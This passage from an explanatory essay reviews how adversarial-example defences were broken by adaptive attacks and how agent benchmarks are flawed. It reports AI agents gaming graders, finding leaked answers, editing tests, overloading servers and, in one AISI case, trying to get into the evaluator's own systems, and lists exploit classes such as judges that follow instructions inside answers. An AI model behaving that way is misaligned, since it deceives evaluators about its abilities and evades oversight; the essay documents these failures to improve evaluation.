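where *x*ᵢ is the image after *i* steps, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the error, α is the size of the step and Proj enforces the limit.

### Defences that only hid the weakness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading ML conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which left the adversarial examples in place but made the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

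One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.66 became 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out which way to change the colour. The researchers who proposed the defence designed an attack for this format, which left the model with 50 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as usual but calculated the gradient as if the row changed smoothly with the colour, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

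The researchers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. They reported 80 per cent robust accuracy for this version, and the new attack reduced it to 30 per cent. Their own paper already contained evidence that their main attack was too weak. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent when they used adversarial examples made for a different model, and an attacker who knows less about a model should not do better than one who knows everything about it.

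Some researchers considered a stronger attack on their own defence and dismissed it. One group, whose defence resized and padded each image at random, wrote that an attack covering more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over many random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for them.

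### A checklist for attacking your own work

The following year, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who propose defences. They observed that people who have worked hard on a defence easily come to believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed. At that point, they wrote, researchers must "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to show that the defence does not work.

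The guidance includes a checklist of about 25 main points, several of which are simple checks that the attack is working. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can turn any picture into a plain grey square. If the attack still fails on some images, it contains a mistake. Doubling the number of steps should also make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

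The checklist also covers combining several attacks. Suppose a model normally labels ten test images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7.

| Images | Model's answer under attack A | Model's answer under attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 to 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 to 10 | Right | Right | Right |
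| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Reporting each attack separately gives an accuracy of 60 per cent. But an attacker can try both attacks on every image and use whichever works, and the model withstands both on only three of the ten images. The correct calculation takes the worst result for each image and then averages across images, rather than averaging each attack's results and then taking the lowest average. Carlini and colleagues add that the difference is often small in practice, because one attack usually does nearly as well as all of them together.

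The first item on the checklist is a warning against following the list mindlessly. A defence could satisfy every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest defences of the time missed at least one. This caution seems right, since adding checklists to a security request had no detectable further benefit in the code-review experiment.

### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers had become more likely to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. In 2017 almost none of the defences that researchers re-tested came with such an attack. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and defeated all of them, although the defences' own authors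 had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed the results.

One of these defences shows how small the mistake can be. It used an ordinary classifier with ten detectors, one for each kind of object. If the classifier labelled an image "cat", the cat detector could reject the image. An attacker therefore had to make the classifier choose a wrong label and the detector for that label accept the image.

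The researchers' own attack on their defence first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong detector was already highest. If the classifier had chosen "cat" but the dog detector had the highest score, the attack kept raising the dog score, which didn't help. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one label at a time and raised only the score of the matching detector. With the detectors set to reject 5 per cent of ordinary images, this reduced robust accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues had at first thought the defence would survive, because its authors "seemed to have done everything right".

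"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) showed how to break thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a specific defence. The paper calls the problem with the developers' tests methodological rather than technical, because known attack methods were enough to break the defences. The developers' usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

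The thirteen defences are not a test of the 2019 guidance. One paper dates from 2018 and seven from 2019, so several teams had probably finished most of their work before the guidance appeared. However, Croce and Hein (2020) observe in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even researchers who try to follow the guidance can fail to test a defence properly.

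### Can a program do the attacking?

Croce and Hein responded by leaving less of the testing to a defence's author. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. They tested 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences that behave randomly. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and by more than 30 in 8 of those.

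One defence had 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack, according to its developers. The best of the four attacks reduced this to 20.44 per cent, and all four together reduced it to 18.50 per cent. Nearly all of the drop came from using a better attack and only about 2 points from combining attacks, which fits the remark in the 2019 guidance.

Tramèr and colleagues disagree that a program can do this testing. They write that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand, because somebody can build a weak defence that stops any given attack. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also did not work directly on defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

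The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Like a secure default, it protects against common mistakes without changing how researchers think. Such a program would have exposed most of the worst overestimates in their sample, but a person still has to look for weaknesses specific to a new design.

RobustBench is a public ranking of image models whose maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, so a model's rank does not depend on its developers' own tests. They exclude three kinds of defence that tend to obstruct attacks without making the model more robust, such as those that behave randomly. The ranking flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the ranking shows each model's lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far.

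In an early version of the ranking, the authors' own test of each of the top three models found a slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did. The best model scored 66.56 per cent in its authors' test and 66.58 per cent with AutoAttack. These were the field's leading defences, so the results may not apply to the average paper, but they show that authors can test their own work severely. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

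### Planting a weakness on purpose

A training program can also test the attack instead of the defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes planting a weakness in the defended model to see whether its developers' own attack finds it.

The researchers keep the whole model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a label. For each test image they make many altered copies, some well within the permitted limit and at least one exactly at the limit. They then train a new last layer to give the copies at the limit a different label from the others. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because a permitted change to the image has altered the model's label. An attack that usually misses such examples is too weak to show that the original model is safe. The researchers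 also check how often random guessing succeeds, to make sure the task is not too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to the tests of defences in thirteen published papers, and the tests in eleven of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had not been broken, and in each case the failure led them to find a serious mistake in the paper.

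The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted weakness for only 4 per cent of images. Their code had let part of the model change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and ran the attack for longer, robust accuracy fell from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less. The other defence included a detector, which its authors had ignored in their attack. An attack designed to account for the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

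This method missed the flaws in two tests that passed. In one paper, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to move each image away from the label the model gave instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. In the other paper, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes another mistake that stronger attacks would not reveal, in which a defence's score depends on what it was allowed to read during the test.

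All thirteen of the original tests were flawed, so the result measures how often the method catches a flawed test, but not how common flawed tests are. It also provides little evidence about false alarms. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also failed the method's check, though Zimmermann and colleagues think even stronger attacks may exist in those cases.

The idea would also work outside image recognition. The email company could file sixty false reports against a shop of its own and see whether its weekly checks detect them. Researchers could do the same with benchmarks, which also have flaws.

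### The record since 2025

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples did not work. They tested whether AI agents could attack such defences by giving each agent a paper and its code and asking it to produce images that defeated the defence. The best agent succeeded against 21 per cent of 51 defences in the form researchers had released them.

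The agents did better on 24 defences from Google's 2020 self-study course on testing robustness. The course presents real defences in simplified code, much like capture-the-flag exercises. One agent defeated 75 per cent of these but only 13 per cent of the defences in their original form. AI agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The gap may still matter for teaching people, because a student who does well on simplified exercises could also struggle with a real research project. However, the study included no human students, and the course's effect on them is unknown.

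Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported failures of defences under adaptive attack, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reported such failures in the researchers' own defence. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* still described adaptive testing of defences for AI agents that use the web as limited in scope.

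### What did the authors lack?

The mistakes in these papers were of several kinds.

| Defence | Problem with the authors' test | Reported robust accuracy | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Dismissed a stronger attack as impossible | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning each image before classifying it | Dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and costly | 46% | 9% |
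| Ten detectors | Attack worked on the wrong detector | 30% | 11% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Error in the code, and too few steps | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Detector that the attack ignored | Attacked only part of the defence | 99% | Below 12% |

Lack of knowledge explains part of the record in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues had to invent some of their methods. It explains much less in 2020, when all the necessary methods were already public. Many authors still seem to have lacked the skill to work out why an attack was failing and change it to fix the problem. This skill is harder to learn from a paper, especially because papers that break a defence usually describe only the attack that worked, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Their own paper describes the whole process for each defence and includes exercises for the reader.

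Lack of effort is a weaker explanation for why researchers failed to break their own defences. Some stopped too soon, but Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the researchers had tried. One team had combined four goals in a single attack, which made it hard to tell which goal was causing trouble, and extra work on an attack like that can make it worse.

The researchers had good reason to want their defences to survive, since a defence that fails their own tests is much harder to publish. The two dismissals at the top of the table look like the reasoning of people who hoped the attack would not work. But nobody measured what the researchers wanted, and an honest mistake can have the same effect. Researchers will search for a coding error that makes their defence look terrible, but they may miss one that makes it look excellent, because they see a successful experiment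 and stop looking. Over many papers, most of the errors that remain will make defences look better than they are, even if no researcher is biased.

Having teams swap defences would help show whether weak self-tests come from lack of skill or from attachment to one's own work. Suppose 40 teams each spent a week attacking their own defence and a week attacking another team's, with half of them starting on their own. If the defences kept 40 per cent robust accuracy against their authors and 25 per cent against the other teams, ownership would be a handicap, since the same people did both jobs. If the figures were equal, lack of skill would be the more likely problem, although authors have the advantage of knowing their own code.

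Better tools help, as AutoAttack showed, but they were not enough for the defences with detectors or for researchers who set up a working attack incorrectly.

The people who broke the defences may also be unusual. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2018 study, the 2019 guidance, the 2020 study, the planted-weakness test and the 2025 benchmark, and several of his co-authors also appear more than once. Few researchers may have the skill to break defences, or few may find it worth their time. By the 2019 guidance's estimate, only one paper set out to re-test earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The results do not depend on this group alone, since Croce and Hein reached similar conclusions independently.

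### How typical are these failures?

People who re-test defences choose which ones to attack, and they are more drawn to those that look weak or interesting, which could make the field look worse than it is. The 2018 study largely avoids this problem because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences before knowing the results and reported all of them, but they wanted each to illustrate a different idea, so they left out similar ones. Many published defences are variants of adversarial training, which has held up better than most other approaches, so their thirteen varied designs probably include more failures than thirteen papers picked at random would.

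Croce and Hein's sample gives a better idea of the usual error because it is larger and includes many such variants. Of its 49 models, 13 lost more than 10 points, 35 lost less, and one lost nothing. This suggests most authors were somewhat too optimistic and a large minority were badly wrong. The true errors may be larger, since AutoAttack also misses some weaknesses.

Re-testing also requires a working copy of the defence. Some authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code. Carlini and colleagues began their 2025 benchmark with 211 varied papers that had published code, but could get the defences from only 46 to run. They stress that this does not mean the other papers were wrong. Authors who keep their code working may also test more carefully, so the defences that nobody can re-test could be worse than those in the record.

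Adaptive attacks went from rare to normal in about three years, and the guidance and the embarrassment of public failures probably both contributed. But there was no comparison group of similar researchers who worked without them, and the early percentages come from small sets of papers that different people chose for different reasons. The change resembles the password experiments, where asking people was more effective at getting them to try than at getting them to choose a strong method.

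All of these researchers were attacking systems they had built to resist attack, in a field where reviewers ask for such tests. The re-tests do not show whether they would also look for attacks on an ordinary recommendation service or spam filter if no reviewer asked them to.

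## Audits of the benchmarks that researchers build

Researchers who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are closer to ordinary builders. They design the tests to measure what a model can do, not to withstand an attack. But the models can now interfere with the measurement.

### How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark tests whether a model can use tools to carry out a task. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) explains the three parts of such a benchmark using the example of booking a flight from San Francisco to Detroit. The booking is the task. The environment is everything the agent can work with, such as a copy of an airline's database. When the agent finishes, a program called the grader checks whether it succeeded, for example by comparing the database with a correct version. The score is usually the share of tasks that the grader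 marks as passed.

In a multiple-choice test, a model can affect its mark only by choosing answers. An agent can often run programs, open files and browse the web, so it may be able to reach the answers or the grader. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach them to look for shortcuts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gives several examples in the *Background* to its research on cheating. In one, the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent.

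The model is therefore in the same position as the rival whose false reports end up in the spam filter's test set. CAISI argues that, for measurement, it matters whether a solution defeats the evaluator's intention, not what the model understood.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of errors, then wrote a checklist for designers. It covers two ways a score can mislead. A task is flawed if an agent can pass it without the ability it is meant to test, or cannot pass it despite having that ability. Grading is flawed if the grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. The researchers then assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten left out information that users needed.

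The researchers chose the ten from the 17 benchmarks that had informed the checklist, favouring popular ones. The results therefore do not show how common such flaws are in general, but they do show that popular benchmarks can have them. According to Kang, correcting the errors in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, changes about 24 per cent of the rankings.

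Some of the flaws had nothing to do with cheating. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its designers varied the numbers in the test data but not the data's shape or layout. Ordinary testing could have prevented both problems.

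The clearest example comes from τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests. Its designers included some impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these, so the grader passes it if the database is unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Since 38 per cent of the airline tasks are impossible, an agent that returns an empty reply scores 38 per cent. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could look up bookings and read the rules, scored 35 per cent.

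Suppose a benchmark has 100 airline tasks, 38 of them impossible. An agent that completes 31 of the 62 possible requests but wrongly changes a booking in all 38 impossible ones scores 31 per cent. An agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent, because it passes every impossible task. If the first agent learned to refuse half of the impossible requests, its score would rise to 50 per cent, although it had become no better at completing the possible ones. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show which had improved, and requiring a reason for each refusal would stop an empty reply from passing.

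### Repairing a benchmark about hacking

Zhu and several of the same colleagues had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites through known vulnerabilities. They applied the checklist to it and found that its grader often counted failed attacks as successes. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the two main repairs.

In nine tasks, the agent had to extract data by making the website's database pause and timing the replies. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without running. The new version requires the agent to submit the extracted data. In three other tasks, the agent had to trick the website into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only that the server had been contacted, and agents were contacting it directly. The server now accepts traffic only from the website.

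The first repair lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points, and the second by up to 10. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so changing nine of them could lower a score on the whole benchmark by at most 22.5 points. The 32.5-point figure therefore probably refers to the affected tasks alone.

CVE-Bench's designers were experts in attacking websites but had overlooked ways to attack their own grader. They found the problem with the forbidden server during a trial run, when a fairly weak agent kept succeeding at a difficult task. Their paper and their later article credit different checklist items with the two discoveries, so it is unclear how much any one item helped. They also had no comparison group of designers who reviewed their work again without the checklist.

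### BenchJack

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a program that attacks benchmarks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). It directs an AI coding agent to find out how a benchmark works, search it for known kinds of flaw, and write an exploit, which is a way to get a high score without doing the tasks. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test, but BenchJack can read all of the benchmark's code beforehand.

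BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks the researchers audited, and near-perfect scores on all except AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of task. It also reported 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | Design mistake | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works on the same machine as the grader and can alter it | Grade the work on a separate machine |
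| Answers within reach | The agent can open the answers in a file or on a website | Keep answers out of the agent's environment |
| Running submitted text | The grader executes part of the agent's answer as a program | Read answers only as data in a fixed format |
| Persuadable judge | A language model that grades answers may follow instructions inside them | Mark clearly where the answer begins and ends, and check results against fixed rules |
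| Loose matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right words | Require a close match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | An empty or broken submission does not count as a failure | Test the grader with an agent that does nothing |
| Trusting the agent's report | The grader reads results from a file that the agent could have written | Recalculate the results independently |
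| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Grant only the necessary access |

The 219 flaws vary greatly in importance. Most affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score. The exploits are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because anyone can run them and check the score. A failed exploit is weaker evidence that a benchmark is safe, because a later one may succeed. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the team's earlier program scored 73 per cent on OSWorld. By May, BenchJack scored above 90 per cent.

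The two audits also give very different impressions of WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on websites. Zhu and colleagues estimated that its flaws raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. BenchJack passed nearly all of its tasks, mainly because it could access the answers and the matching was loose. A designer needs to know both how far particular grading errors inflate scores, which Zhu and colleagues measured, and how much a determined attacker could gain, which BenchJack measured.

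### Thirty questions and a repair loop

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions. Most cover a specific mistake, such as leaving the answers where the agent can read them. One recommends running an agent that gives empty responses on every task, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. Only the last two require open-ended adversarial thinking. To satisfy them, designers must attack the whole evaluation before release and ask "what if the agent controlled this?" about everything the grader reads.

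Like Shostack's questions, this last question is about the system itself, and designers can answer it by tracing where each piece of information comes from. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether designers find more flaws with the list than without it, and in the code-review experiment, giving reviewers a checklist helped little beyond asking them to look for security problems.

The researchers also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. After each successful exploit, a second AI agent changed the benchmark to block it, and BenchJack attacked again. The first repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack looked for new exploits, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had deeper problems that small code changes could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place.

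On those four benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers had selected the four because the first repair had worked well on them, so the result does not apply to the other six. The same program carried out both the attacks and the final test, so a different attacker might still succeed, as with defences against adversarial examples.

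In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues tested their repairs with stronger models than the one that helped make them. They also added an agent that tries to solve each task honestly, because an overly strict grader can reject correct work. On KernelBench, where all tasks share one grader, the success rate of previously reported exploits fell from 62 per cent to zero. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line and each task has its own tests, it fell only from 50 to 39 per cent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later version that separates the grader from the agent before the first attack, which avoids patching a design that needs replacing.

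### How often models cheat

A benchmark that models could cheat on may still give useful results if they seldom cheat. Zhong and colleagues measured an intermediate case, in which they told three leading models to cheat but did not show them the grader's code. The models cheated successfully on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16 per cent).

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman summarise CAISI's search for unprompted cheating in old records of agents' work on ordinary evaluations. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds an answer it should not have, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3 per cent of records on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and at least 4.8 per cent on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. In some CVE-Bench tasks, models overloaded a server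 instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

| Who tried to cheat | Benchmark | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack, which could read the grader's code | Terminal-Bench | Nearly all 89 tasks |
| Models told to cheat without seeing the grader's code | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 tasks (15%) |
| BenchJack, which could read the grader's code | SWE-bench Verified | Nearly all 500 tasks |
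| Models in ordinary evaluations | SWE-bench Verified | At least 0.1% of records by finding answers, and 0.2% by gaming the grader |

The low figures for ordinary evaluations are minimums and come from models now more than a year old. Other researchers have found much higher rates on other tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, gamed the scoring in 30.4 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Evaluators therefore cannot reliably judge how inflated a particular score is from exploitable flaws alone, and also have to examine what the models did.

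Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had examined for cheating sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent of attempts. AISI reads the records by hand before publishing results and, to its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

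In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, so it had no solution. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, because AISI had secured those systems. Asking models about their behaviour could not reliably replace such precautions, because they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

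### Did the designers lack an adversarial mindset?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "evaluation pipelines have not internalized an adversarial mindset". This must be a claim about the people who design the pipelines, but Wang's team examined finished benchmarks and did not study how anyone had made them. The flaws they found could have several causes.

The threat may simply have been new. SWE-bench, WebArena and AgentBench came out in 2023, when agents were much less capable. In its Cybench records, CAISI found that only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most recent models it had tested, had successfully used answers from the internet. But newness doesn't explain the flaws in FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, two 2026 benchmarks that BenchJack also defeated, because several organisations had publicised such cheating by then.

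Designers may also have lacked time or tools. Wang and colleagues call it impractical to audit every new benchmark by hand. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI could not feasibly read all its records, so it built an AI tool to search them. AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may prevent outside evaluators from checking results properly. Kang points out that the best-funded AI companies have made these mistakes too, so money alone does not prevent them, though these companies can also be short of time.

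Other designers had thought about interference but defended against it badly. SWE-Lancer, which is based on paid freelance programming jobs, keeps its test files in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the files without knowing the password and score 100 per cent. SWE-bench Verified restores its original tests before grading, and CAISI found that this stopped several models that had edited the tests. BenchJack still succeeded by adding a new file that the benchmark did not remove. These designers seem to have lacked skill more than attention, like the freelancers who protected passwords with MD5.

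The claim is most convincing for tests that are very easy to run. Running an agent that does nothing takes little time and no special tools, yet τ-bench became widely used with a grader that failed this test. The most likely explanation is that nobody thought to try it. A researcher could check the claim by asking designers to attack their own benchmarks before they see an audit. Designers who find the main flaw within an hour had probably never looked for it, while those who search for a week and miss it need better skills or tools.

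### Have designers changed their habits?

Some researchers have started using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of investment banking work meets every relevant item and that an agent that does nothing scores zero. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes trial runs that exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. They also keep the final test data away from the agent and have a separate agent calculate the score. They admit one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

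These are the designers' own assessments, and people who publish a completed checklist are probably more careful than average. But the trial runs in *Automating ML for Science* led to changes in the benchmark, which is better evidence of a new habit than a completed checklist.

CAISI also changed its practices after finding cheating in its records. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, allows only approved websites in cybersecurity tests, and has rewritten unclear instructions. For example, the old rules for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the program's source code. Because these changes followed the cheating, they show that evaluators can learn from attacks but not that they foresee them.

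Serious flaws remained common in 2026. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if the benchmark offered an unintended shortcut, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0 per cent of records from OpenAI's Frontier Science benchmark and in 66.7 per cent of tasks in the newer AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it had added between 0.45 and 1.00 to a score with a maximum of 1.

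Those two percentages are not averages for all 15 benchmarks, and some cases are debatable. In one AutoLab task, an agent had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. It submitted the best published design and received full marks, and the record shows no sign that it had searched for one itself. This was sensible if the aim was to get a good procedure, and cheating only if the task was meant to test discovery. A designer who had asked beforehand how an agent might succeed without searching would have had to decide which of these aims the task had.

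### Checklists that conferences require

Conferences could reach many more designers than a voluntary checklist could. NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, requires authors to complete a form with each paper, and *ACED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark paper from October, still includes it. The 2024 version has 15 questions on matters such as limitations, statistical uncertainty, computing resources and ethics. One covers safeguards for data or models that people could misuse, but none covers how a model could get a high score without doing the task. Designers could therefore answer every question honestly and still publish a benchmark that gives a score of 38 per cent to an agent that does nothing.

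*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI feedback improves authors' checklist answers. Before the 2024 deadline, volunteers could send their paper and completed checklist to an assistant based on GPT-4, which commented on each answer. The assistant received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using it, 70 per cent found it useful and 70 per cent planned to make changes.

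Most of the changes that authors described were to the form. Fourteen said they would explain their answers better, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Authors resubmitted 40 papers, and for 39 of them they had rewritten at least one explanation. More than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues compared the forms but not the papers, so the trial doesn't show that the research improved. The trial also had no comparison group, and authors often revise papers just before a deadline anyway.

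The researchers then attacked their own assistant by having another language model use its comments to rewrite the explanations, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new explanations mentioned invented computer hardware or linked to code that did not exist, and the assistant accepted them.

A conference could make such invention harder by asking for results that reviewers can check. It could require every benchmark paper to report the score of an agent that does nothing and to include the code for that test. Authors would then have to try at least one attack before submitting, even if they had never thought to.
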